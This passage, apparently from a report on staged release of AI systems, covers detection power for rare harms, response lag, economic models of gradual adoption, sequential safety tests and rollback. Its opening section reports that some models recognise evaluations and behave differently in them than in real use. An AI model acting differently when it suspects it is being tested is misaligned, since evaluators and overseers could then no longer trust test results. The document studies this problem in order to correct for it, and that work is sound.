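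The size of the effect also differs between models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. It also cites a 2026 study in which models' explicit remarks about being tested had limited effect on their behaviour. Fable 5.2 is newer than the models in both studies, so these results may not apply to it.

Developers have reported more fully on how often models recognise tests than on how much this changes the results. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results for three families of extreme scenarios from its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model often recognised them as tests. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside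 evaluator has since declined to assess another of Anthropic's models for the same reason.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported that recognition of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the records from its automated behaviour audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. The 43% gives some information about *a* in the formula but none about *k*, so it cannot be used to correct a failure rate.

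A limited release can provide some of the data needed to correct failure rates measured in tests. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track the difference between a model's performance in tests and in comparable real use. If a failure is common enough to appear in both the tests and the cohort, a developer could divide its rate in the cohort by its rate in the tests to get a correction factor. Applying that factor to a severe failure that has never appeared in the cohort assumes that a model's recognition that it is being tested affects both kinds of failure equally. A model that behaves the same way in tests and real use when the stakes are low might not do so when they are high.

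## Weighing limited exposure against detection power

Tests before release will miss some harms, and a limited release can reveal these only by letting them happen. If the developer notices a share s of harmful events, a 95% chance of noticing at least one requires n = 3/(ps) units of exposure. Multiplying both sides by the harm rate p gives the number of harmful events to expect in a release of that size:

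n × p = 3/s

The harm rate does not appear on the right side, so the expected number of cases is the same whether the harm affects one user in a thousand or one in a billion, although a rarer harm requires a larger release. A developer needs a release large enough for three expected cases if it notices every case, or 30 if it notices a tenth of them.

### Harm before the first detection

A developer would normally stop the release at the first harmful event it noticed, so fewer people would be harmed than if the release ran to its full size. If the developer notices each harmful event with probability s (the sensitivity), the chance that the first one it notices is the kth to happen is (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ × s, and k averages 1/s. At a sensitivity of 10%, an average of ten harmful events happen, including the one noticed, before the developer can stop the release, and there is about a 5% chance of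 more than 28.

At a constant harm rate and sensitivity, the average number of people harmed by the time of the first detection doesn't depend on how many people have access or how quickly the developer adds them. Suppose the harm occurs once per million user-months and the developer notices one case in ten. One million users would have one case a month, and the first detection would take ten months on average. One billion users would have 1,000 cases a month, and the first detection would take about seven hours on average. Both releases would harm an average of ten people by then.

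If the developer stops the release on noticing a case, but the release may end before that happens, the expected number of cases is the detection power divided by the sensitivity, s. With 95% power and 10% sensitivity, the expected number is 9.5, compared with 30 if the developer continued the release after noticing a case.

Staging can still lower the number of early cases if it changes one of the assumptions. If a developer watches a small cohort closely enough to notice half of all cases instead of a tenth, an average of two cases would occur by the first detection instead of ten. A slow schedule also helps if the developer replaces the model with one that lacks the fault before anyone notices the harm. Staging can also help when many cases happen at once, whereas the calculation assumes they happen one at a time. If a faulty update wipes every user's files at midnight, releasing it to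 only 10,000 people limits the loss to that group.

### The value of a short response lag

Otherwise, staging saves people mainly during the response lag, the time from the first detected event to the moment when further harm stops. If u people have access and the lag lasts L months, the expected total is

1/s + u × p × L

The table uses the same harm rate and sensitivity, with a lag of two weeks, or about half a month.

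| Users with access | Average time to first detection | Cases up to first detection | Cases during the lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 83 years | 10 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 1 million | 10 months | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 100 million | 3 days | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 billion | 7 hours | 10 | 500 | 510 |

A gradual schedule prevents many of the same cases without keeping the release at one size for years. Suppose the developer starts with 10,000 users, multiplies the cohort by ten each month, and stops adding users as soon as it notices a case. It has a 57% chance of first noticing one when ten million people have access and a 33% chance when 100 million do. The lag then causes an average of 19 cases instead of 500, and the expected total is 29 instead of 510. However, most people wait five months for access.

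A developer could also release to everyone and respond faster. Among one billion users, about 33 cases would occur during a lag of one day and about 1.4 during a lag of one hour. But a developer can only respond that fast if it recognises the harm from the first case. If the developer acts on the second noticed case, the average number of cases by then doubles to 2/s, or 20 at a sensitivity of 10%.

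Delayed injuries make a quick response less useful. If each injury appears two months after the use that caused it, two months of harmful use have already taken place when the first injury is detected. Even if the developer withdrew the system immediately, about 2,000 more injuries would follow among one billion users, compared with about two among one million.

### Three harms compared

How much these numbers matter depends on the harm. The table compares an agent that sometimes pays a bill twice, a chatbot whose medical advice sometimes causes a permanent injury, and a system that could help someone start a pandemic. All the rates and sensitivities are invented.

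| | Double payment | Permanent injury | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate per user-month | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| User-months for 95% detection power | 60,000 | 30 million | 300 billion |
| Expected cases in that exposure | 6 | 30 | 3 |
| Average cases up to first detection | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Cases in a two-week lag, 1 million users | 50 | 0.5 | 0.000005 |
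| Cases in a two-week lag, 1 billion users | 50,000 | 500 | 0.005 |

The double payment is reversible, so a limited release suits it well. With 60,000 users, the developer has a 95% chance of noticing the fault within a month, and it can refund everyone affected. Starting small is still worthwhile because, at $100 per payment, two weeks of errors among one billion users would require $5 million in refunds and cause trouble for people whose accounts ran short of money.

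The permanent injury is severe, but people accept small numbers of such injuries from medicines and cars. A cohort of one million would need 30 months to reach 95% power, so the developer will probably have to enlarge the release without knowing whether the fault exists. Before the first detection, better monitoring prevents the most injuries, with an increase in sensitivity from 10% to 20% preventing an average of five. After a full release, the lag matters far more, since cutting it from two weeks to one day would prevent about 467 injuries.

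Even perfect monitoring and an instant response would not help with the pandemic, because the first pandemic detected would be the disaster the developer was trying to prevent. Detection power can never exceed the probability that the harm happens. If a developer will accept at most a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic during a release, that release has at most a one in 10,000 chance of revealing the danger. The developer also can't establish safety by waiting, because it would need 30,000 years of full use without a pandemic to show with 95% confidence that a year of full use causes fewer than 0.0001 expected pandemics.

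*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It breaks expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how widely the harm spreads. A developer can catch harmful actions through review, undo the damage, or remove the system's ability to cause it. Neither review nor the ability to undo other damage can substitute for preventing irreversible harm.

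### What delay can buy when observation cannot help

If a harm is too severe to let happen even once, delaying a wider release is useful only if people use the time, for example to build safeguards, prepare defences against malicious users, or look for precursor events that are safe to observe.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled how much safety research could protect against catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In Gan's model, using an AI system of a given capability adds risk each month, and advancing to a more capable system adds risk that depends on the size of the advance. Slowing development spreads the same advance over more months, so it prolongs exposure to the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, unless safety research reduces both.

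In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk at about 1%, but will allow a delay of only 12 months because a rival might catch up. Without further safety research, the final model's monthly hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. With all the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, including the delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

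One policy that can meet both begins with a period of safety research alone, then follows the full-speed development path. Because the supply of computing power keeps growing, starting development later leaves more of it free for safety. At the lowest productivity for which a version of this policy works, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. These figures come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan's analysis is more useful for showing what a pause depends on than for its figures. If a company spent a pause using all its computing power to serve customers, the danger from the existing model would continue and no safety research would take place.

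### Three economic models of gradual adoption

Economists have studied the same choice for society as a whole. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that paper's assumption about how people learn of the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) adds the option of a limited trial and assumes that the developer is more optimistic than the public.

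| Model | What provides information | When it favours slow adoption | When it favours fast adoption | When it favours a limited start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | The passage of time | Damage would be large and may be irreversible | Damage would be small and the technology improves quickly | Some sectors would suffer much less damage than others |
| Gans | Use | Adoption is irreversible but looks worthwhile | Adoption is reversible and the chance of harm is not too high | Adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is moderate |
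| Guerreiro and colleagues | Use, with small trials especially informative | Release is irreversible and expected harm exceeds the benefit, in which case they forbid it | Expected benefit exceeds expected harm | Expected harm exceeds the benefit but release is reversible |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some probability that the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, a share of the sectors already using it cannot switch back, and the damage they suffer grows as the technology improves. While no disaster happens, people become more confident that none will. A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds

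chance of a disaster that year × chance of being unable to switch back × discounted loss if stuck

Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, a 5% chance each year, and half the sectors using the technology are stuck. Multiplying these three percentages gives a 0.5% yearly chance that a given sector gets stuck. If the damage is three times the sector's output and the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, the discounted loss is about 193 years' worth of current output. The expected loss is then 96% of output a year, and the new technology initially produces no more than the old one, so the sector should wait. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, the expected loss rises to 525% of output, because the damage grows almost as fast as the model discounts it.

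This explains Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result, that slower adoption can be better when a technology improves faster. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead. In both cases, companies adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. They show that a regulator could improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most vulnerable sectors until the danger looks small enough.

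The decades of delay depend heavily on how long a disaster would take to become apparent. If that took one year on average instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption in about seven years at the lower growth rate. In the model, a society also learns equally fast whether it uses the technology nowhere or everywhere. That may be realistic for weaknesses that researchers can find in a laboratory, but not for a rare side effect that appears only after millions of user-months.

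Gans assumes the opposite. In a model with two periods, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of people who use it. Let f be the probability that it is harmful, b the benefit per period, d the damage if it is harmful, and δ the weight given to the second period. If adoption is reversible, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − f × d + δ × (1 − f) × b

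With a benefit of 1, damage of 5 and a weight of 0.9, a society that could learn nothing should adopt only if f is below 20%. When use provides information, the limit rises to 32%. At 30%, for example, society expects to lose 0.5 in the first period. It then keeps the technology only if it proved harmless, which is worth 0.63, so the total is 0.13. (The paper's stated limit has a sign error in the denominator. The payoff above gives (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).)

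The answer changes if society can't reverse adoption. With the same payoffs, society should adopt nothing at a 30% chance of harm, but at 20% it should give the technology to half the population first, because everyone else can still avoid the harm if it appears. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility can justify caution, but finds that a moderately pessimistic society may want to adopt a little to learn. In a commentary for a wider audience, Gans (2024) also recommends making adoption easier to reverse.

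Guerreiro and colleagues assume that small trials are disproportionately informative. If κ is the number of users that guarantees useful information, a trial of m users provides it with probability (m/κ)ᵃ, where a is less than 1. When a is 0.5, a trial with 1% of κ has a 10% chance of providing information. If immediate release has a positive expected value, everyone gets access at once. If not, and release is reversible, the best trial size is

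m = κ × (a × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1 − a))

up to a maximum of κ. Here N is the whole population and Λ is the expected future gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected loss per trial user.

For example, suppose N is one billion, κ is ten million and a is 0.5. Suppose also that the information would be worth $1 per person and the expected net loss is $100 per trial user. The formula then gives a trial of 2.5 million users, with a 50% chance of providing information. If the expected net loss is instead $1,000 per trial user, the trial shrinks to 25,000 users and the chance falls to 5%.

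The assumption about small trials does not hold for rare harms. Suppose instead that the developer learns only by noticing a case, and that ten million user-months give 95% detection power. With a trial of 25,000 users, the developer would have a 0.7% chance of noticing a case, rather than 5%. The first trial users would each add about $300 of expected value. If the loss is $100 per user, the best trial size is about 3.7 million users. If the loss is $1,000 per user, there should be no trial, because each user costs more than the information is worth. The formula of Guerreiro and colleagues better fits harms that a small group can reveal, such as a tendency to mislead most users.

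They model an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. A trial then has no value, and the regulator must either permit the system or forbid it. This omits the benefit of protecting people who do not yet have access, which is why Gans can favour a partial start in the same situation.

Guerreiro and colleagues also recommend that a regulator set the size of the trial and then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. Taxes on harm may not restrain an optimistic developer enough, because it underestimates what it will owe for future damage. The 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* had favoured mandatory testing combined with liability. The researchers cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of a trial meant to provide information. Such a release can also give defenders time, a benefit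 their model leaves out.

### Later work on limits and competition

A regulator may not know what a developer is learning, or whether it is learning anything, so Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for the policy that does best in the worst case. They warn of "weak optimism", when the absence of disaster makes a developer just confident enough to continue, though society would prefer to stop on the same evidence. A month without a rare harm can easily have this effect, because it is weak evidence of safety but gives no reason to stop. Under a simple tax on development, the losses to society could be unlimited. A cap on the technology's scale prevents this, and the regulator should raise the cap only when its own evidence improves.

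*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who learns about a technology both from its use and from the passage of time. The policy that does best in the worst case is a limit on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. This result still holds if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer. The model does not give a value for the limit. It also assumes that no one can reduce the technology's scale later, which fits published AI model files better than a chatbot that the developer can switch off.

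Competition can undermine a decision to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which more time before deployment makes the system safer, but a leader and a follower each weigh the payoffs of deploying. If a cautious developer turns users away and they go to a rival whose system has the same fault, the delay does not protect them.

### Counting the costs of delay

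People who wait for a useful system lose its benefits, and some suffer harms that it would have prevented. In Gan's scenario, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services under the policy with an 8% risk of catastrophe, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the smallest loss under a policy of this kind is 4.1%.

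These drawbacks can reverse a decision about a limited release. Suppose a health assistant prevents one serious injury per ten million user-months by spotting dangerous combinations of medicines. There is a 50% chance that it also has a fault that causes one such injury per million user-months. The developer can release it to one billion people now, or to one million of them for a month and then to the rest. The developer normally notices one injury in ten and needs two weeks to correct the fault, during which the service continues.

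| Choice | Expected injuries caused | Injuries not prevented during the pilot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 255 | 0 | 255 |
| One-month pilot, usual monitoring | 231 | 100 | 331 |
| One-month pilot, every injury noticed | 94 | 100 | 194 |

When the developer counts both the injuries that the assistant causes and those it would have prevented, the pilot with the usual monitoring is the worst choice. That pilot has only a 9.5% chance of revealing the fault if there is one, so it usually postpones the 500 injuries during the response lag without preventing them. A pilot in which the developer notices every injury has a 63% chance of revealing the fault, which is enough to justify the delay. If the developer counted only the injuries that the assistant causes, both pilots would look better than a full release.

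The figures would change if people had other ways to get the same help. If a rival's assistant prevented just as many injuries, no injuries would go unprevented because of the pilot. All injuries also count equally in the total, although the people harmed by the fault may not be the people the assistant would have protected. A developer may also feel more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent.

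When the possible harm is a catastrophe, the value of delaying a release depends on whether the delay reduces the danger. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, argues that a pause is justified only if people can learn about the harms during it or are already very worried about them. The same applies to time spent on safeguards. Suppose the health assistant also has a 1% chance of eventually enabling an attack that would injure one million people. If a month of work on safeguards reduced that chance to 0.9%, it would prevent an expected 1,000 injuries, ten times as many as the delay would allow. If the developer spent the month only watching the pilot for an attack, it would probably see nothing and leave the risk at 1%.

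## Setting release stages, monitoring rules and stopping rules

A developer can turn these calculations into a release plan in five steps:

1. State the tolerated number of harms, H, which is the largest expected number of cases the developer would accept in one stage.
2. Choose a first cohort that stays within H at the highest harm rate that testing has left possible.
3. Set the observation time, including any delay between use and harm.
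4. Define the stopping event and name the person who can halt the release.
5. If the stage ends without a stopping event, calculate the largest next stage that stays within H.

Suppose 3,000 realistic tests, each equivalent to one user-month, produced no failure. By the rule of three, the harm rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 user-months. A developer that tolerates 30 cases could therefore start with 30,000 people for one month. Before launch, it should write down what event would stop the release, because afterwards it will have a reason to classify such an event as something else.

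### How fast a release can grow

After no events in a total exposure of E, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 3/E. If the next stage has an exposure of gE, the expected number of events at that rate is

gE × 3/E = 3g

After tenfold growth, the expected number of events could therefore be as high as 30, whether the release grows from 1,000 user-months to 10,000 or from 10 million to 100 million. To keep the expected number within the limit H, the growth factor g can be at most H/3, or sH/3 if the developer notices only a share s of cases.

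A low tolerance makes exposure grow very slowly. If H is 1, each stage can be only a third as large as all past exposure, so total exposure would need 40 stages to grow 100,000-fold. It would need five if it grew tenfold at each stage.

The figure of 3g is a worst case that assumes the event rate equals its upper bound, and a developer that halts at the first noticed case will usually see far fewer events. A Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior is lower, with about g expected events and a g/(1 + g) chance of at least one.

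Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, studied the same question for self-driving vehicles. Their method asks only for P, the prior probability that the system has no fault that could cause the harm. It then assumes the worst about the remaining probability. If x is the chance that a fault would have stayed hidden so far, the chance of no event in the next stage is at least the smallest value, over all x, of

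(P + (1 − P) × x^(1 + g)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

When P is 90% and g is 5, the smallest value is 94%, which occurs when x is 69%. The worst case is therefore a fault that would probably have stayed hidden until now but would probably appear in a stage five times as long.

| Next stage as a multiple of past exposure (g) | Expected events at the 95% bound | Chance of at least one event, uniform prior | Prior confidence (P) needed for a 95% chance of no event |
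|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 17% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 82% |
| 5 | 15 | 83% | 92% |
| 10 | 30 | 91% | 93% |
| 100 | 300 | 99% | just under 95% |

The clean record raises confidence from 50% to 95% when the next stage is small, but barely raises it when the next stage is a hundredfold expansion.

Growth also shortens the time that a clean record covers. With g at 5 and a constant number of vehicles, one clean year covers the next five. Bishop and colleagues show that if vehicles join at a constant rate, one clean year covers only the next √(g + 1) − 1 years, or about 1.45. An AI product can grow much faster. If its users increase tenfold every month, total exposure reaches six times its current value in about 24 days, however long the release has already run.

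Under this method, a single event removes all confidence, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial chance of having no fault is plausible only for very simple systems, so the assumption doesn't suit a general chatbot. Its developer might instead be 90% confident that the harm rate is below one in 100 million user-months. In a stage of one million user-months, a rate that low adds at most a 1% chance of a case, so the table still roughly applies. In a stage of one billion user-months, it could produce ten cases, so the table no longer applies.

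The possibility that the prior safety argument is wrong can account for most of the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a safety analysis that puts the chance of a mishap at one in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 100, the overall chance is about one in 1,000. Safe operation quickly removes that doubt, since a system that fails once in 100 missions would almost never complete 1,000 without a mishap. Removing the doubt would take far longer if the possible true figure were one in a million instead of one in 100.

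### Checking the results every day

A developer will want to check the results every day, and this does not make the bound less reliable while the count is zero. If the true rate is p, the bound 3/E falls below p only once the exposure E passes 3/p, and the release has a 5% chance of reaching that exposure without an event. The chance that the bound is ever wrong before the first event is therefore 5%, however often the developer checks.

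The guarantee weakens if the release continues after an event. There is a 7.6% chance that the zero-event bound or the one-event bound is wrong at some point, and later bounds increase that chance.

Repeated checks are a bigger problem for ordinary tests against a background rate. If a developer expects ten background cases a month and raises an alarm at 16, each monthly test has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm, and a year of monthly tests has a 45% chance of at least one. Tests on a running total reuse earlier data, so the chance over the year is lower, but it still rises with every check. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix repeatedly ran tests designed for a single use, hoping to catch faults early.

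Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, provided a test for data that arrive over time. Suppose a harmless system would have produced μ cases so far, and a harmful one would multiply that number by r. After c cases, the likelihood ratio of "harmful" to "harmless" is

rᶜ × e^(−(r − 1)μ)

Let α be the false-alarm rate and β the chance of missing a real increase. The developer raises an alarm when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and accepts the system as harmless when it falls to β/(1 − α). If both error rates are 5%, these limits are 19 and 1/19. For a doubling of the rate, taking logarithms gives two simple rules:

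alarm if c ≥ 4.25 + 1.44μ

accept if c ≤ 1.44μ − 4.25

In the example of ten background cases a month, μ is 5 after half a month. At that point, twelve cases would raise the alarm, and two or fewer would end the monitoring. By the end of the month the alarm threshold is 19, compared with 16 for a single check, but the developer can usually decide sooner. By Wald's approximation, the test ends on average when μ is about 7 if the system doubles the rate and about 9 if it is harmless. A single test with the same error rates needs a μ of about 16. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

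If the harm never occurs without the AI system, Wald's test reduces to the rule of three. One case is enough to raise an alarm, and an exposure of 3/p without a case is enough to reject a harm rate of p.

### Sequential tests in vaccine monitoring

Wald's test works best when the developer has guessed r correctly. Vaccine researchers rarely know r in advance, so they often use the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) sets out the version for event counts. It uses whichever r fits the data best, which is c/μ. When c is greater than μ, the logarithm of the ratio is

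c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

Researchers raise an alarm when this reaches a critical value, and they stop without an alarm when μ reaches a limit set in advance. They calculate the critical value beforehand so that the false-alarm rate over the whole period is, for example, 5%. The table uses a critical value of 3.5.

| Background cases expected so far (μ) | Cases for an alarm, Wald's test for a doubling | Cases for an alarm, MaxSPRT |
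|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 19 | 20 |

The two tests differ most for very rare events. When only 0.01 cases would be expected from the background rate, MaxSPRT needs one case to signal, whereas Wald's test for a doubling of that rate needs five.

People who monitor vaccine safety often consider one case too few for an alarm. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring a minimum number of events before an alarm can increase power and shorten the expected time to an alarm, at the same false-alarm rate (*Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, the published version of the 2015 paper). This works because alarms based on one or two early cases use up part of the permitted false-alarm rate. For a severe AI harm, a developer may still prefer to halt at the first case and investigate.

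Silva and Kulldorff recommend collecting data as often as possible and testing whenever new data arrive. But the results can mislead if data collection changes during monitoring. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of weekly monitoring in the United States in which an older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had shifted over time, most likely because data collection had improved. An AI developer that upgrades its monitoring halfway through a release could see a similar false increase in harm. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that these tests also assume that data from earlier checks will not change. Late reports and reclassified cases violate that assumption.

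### Bounds that stay valid at all times

A confidence sequence gives the developer a range of possible harm rates at every check. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines a 95% confidence sequence as a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance of all containing the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the 95% for an ordinary interval applies only to a sample size chosen in advance.

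One way to construct such a sequence uses likelihood ratios again. After x events in n trials, the developer keeps every rate p for which

1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ) < 20

The left side is the data's average likelihood across all possible rates, divided by the data's likelihood at rate p. If p is the true rate, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

After 10,000 user-months without an event, the highest rate not ruled out is 12.2 in 10,000, about four times the rule-of-three bound. If one event has occurred by then, it is 14.9 in 10,000, compared with 4.74 in 10,000 for the ordinary bound. Giving more weight to low rates in the average would tighten these limits. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) develops bounds for events whose rate changes over time.

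For a harm that would halt the release at once, the rule of three is valid and gives a tighter bound than a confidence sequence. Confidence sequences are more useful for minor events that the developer expects to keep counting.

### Algorithms for software rollouts

Software companies have automated parts of this process. In a canary test, a small random group gets the new version and a comparison group keeps the old one. Lindon and colleagues test for any difference between the two groups' whole distributions, because a serious fault may not change the average. For example, very long delays before a video starts could become more common while the average delay stays the same. With their test, companies can check the results continuously while keeping the false-alarm rate fixed.

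*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses the size of each release stage. The company sets a loss budget and a tolerance, such as a 5% chance of exceeding the budget during the whole release. The algorithm does not limit the expected loss, or how large the loss could be if it exceeds the budget.

The algorithm divides the tolerated chance of exceeding the budget among the stages, so with ten equal shares each stage gets about 0.5%. It then predicts the total loss by the end of the next stage from the average and variance of past results, assuming a normal distribution. It makes the next stage as large as it can while keeping the chance of exceeding the budget within that stage's share, up to half of the available users. The other half serve as the comparison group.

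Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users each. The releases exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, below the 5% tolerance, even when individual results were far from normally distributed. The algorithm failed when the product's effect kept getting worse, because results from past stages made the next one look too safe.

The algorithm also fails, for a different reason, when harms are rare and the losses very large. Suppose a fault causes a $10 million loss once per million user-months, which averages $10 per user-month. The company sets a budget of $20 million and starts with 10,000 users. There is a 99% chance that no loss occurs in the first month, and the measured average and variance are then both zero. The algorithm would predict no loss at any release size and expand to half of all users. If that is 500 million people, the expected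 loss in the next month is $5 billion. Ordinary variation in other results, such as revenue, might slow the expansion, but it contains no information about the fault.

A developer can instead set the budget as a number of events. With a uniform prior and no events so far, the chance of at least h events in the next stage is (g/(1 + g))ʰ, where g is the next stage's exposure divided by past exposure. To keep the chance of more than ten events below 5%, g can be at most 3.2, close to the 3.3 that the growth rule gives when H is 10. To keep the chance of even one event below 5%, the next stage can be no larger than one-nineteenth of past exposure.

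### When the model, its safeguards or its tools change

All of these rules assume that the system stays the same. The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, argue that this requirement may be too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much worse. They suggest combining the old version's record with φ, the developer's confidence that the new version is no worse.

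Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculated how much this can achieve. They assume that φ applies whatever the old version's true failure rate was. Let p be the rate the developer must stay below and ε the much lower rate it was aiming for. Even with an unlimited clean record for the old version, the guaranteed confidence after n clean trials of the new one is

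φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Before any trials of the new version, this equals φ. If φ is 90%, no record of the old version, however long, can guarantee more than 90% confidence in the new one. But the old record still reduces the amount of testing the new version needs. If p is one in 100,000 and ε is negligible, 75,000 clean user-months with the new version raise the confidence to 95%, whereas the rule of three would require 300,000.

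Under the slightly weaker assumption that φ is only the overall chance that the new version is no worse than the old one, more good evidence about the old version can eventually lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one. A very long record shows that the old version was extremely safe, but the new version could still be worse and too dangerous.

For AI systems, what carries over depends on the change.

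| Change | What the old record still supports |
|---|---|
| The developer adds a filter that can only block outputs | Most claims, because the remaining failures should be a subset of the earlier ones |
| The developer loosens a safeguard | Claims about requests that the safeguard never affected |
| The developer retrains the model | A prior, limited by confidence that the retraining did no harm |
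| The system gets a new tool, such as access to bank accounts | Nothing about harms caused through that tool |

Even the first row has exceptions, since users who know about a new filter may check the answers less carefully.

A fix after a harmful event is also a change, and developers may be tempted to restart the count at zero. Suppose the true harm rate produces an average of two cases per stage and none of the fixes works. Each stage has a 13.5% chance of having no cases, so the developer has a 52% chance of at least one clean stage in five attempts.

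*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a more cautious rule that Littlewood and Wright published in 1997. It keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the fix changed nothing. With a uniform prior, an assessor who wants 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will be free of failures needs 4,602 uses without a failure. The required total rises to 9,229 after one failure and 13,855 after two. Salako and Muhammad's own worst-case priors require several times as many uses.

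Developers can make later comparisons easier by recording the version, the settings and each failure's type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records without the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

Developers can replace a model before they have gathered enough evidence about it. If a new version is released every six weeks, a cohort of 10,000 users provides about 14,000 user-months per version. A harm that occurs once in a million user-months then has about a 1.4% chance of occurring in the cohort before the version is replaced. Doubt about individual updates also accumulates. If a developer makes eight independent updates a year and is 90% confident that each one did not make the system worse, the chance that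 none of them did is only 43%. At 99% confidence per update, it is 92%.

Screening updates before release can raise φ, but the screening itself must be tested. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of upgrades to AI components, the first check caught six of eight faulty upgrades. With so few cases, the check could be missing up to 60% of faults. In 15 runs of six upgrade rounds each, the full process let no unsafe upgrade into use. Installing every upgrade without checks led to unsafe activations in all runs by the fourth round. The final task success rate was lower with the checks, at 67.4% instead of 72.9%.

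### Rolling back a release

Rollback means returning users to an earlier version. A developer that hosts its own model can do this quickly if it has kept the old version ready to run, has enough computers for it and has checked that it still works with users' saved data. The developer also needs to know that the earlier version lacks the fault. Practising the rollback before launch lets the developer measure the response lag for use in the calculations.

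Rollback prevents new harmful use but cannot undo what has already happened. Deleted files stay deleted, and payments scheduled by an agent may still go through after the developer withdraws the agent. The developer therefore needs a list of affected users and a way to contact them.

A developer can't roll back a model after releasing its weights (the numbers that make it work) for download. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own computers, alter it and pass it on. The developer can remove the official download, publish a corrected version or forbid further use in the licence, but existing copies would remain. If one million people kept using faulty copies for three years, a harm rate of one case per million user-months would be expected to cause 36 cases that the developer could not prevent.

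A clean record from the hosted model is also weaker evidence about the downloaded one, because users can run the downloaded model without the developer's filters or train it not to refuse. It therefore makes sense to release weights last, if at all, and to judge that step by the harm the copies could do for as long as they exist.

### A complete schedule

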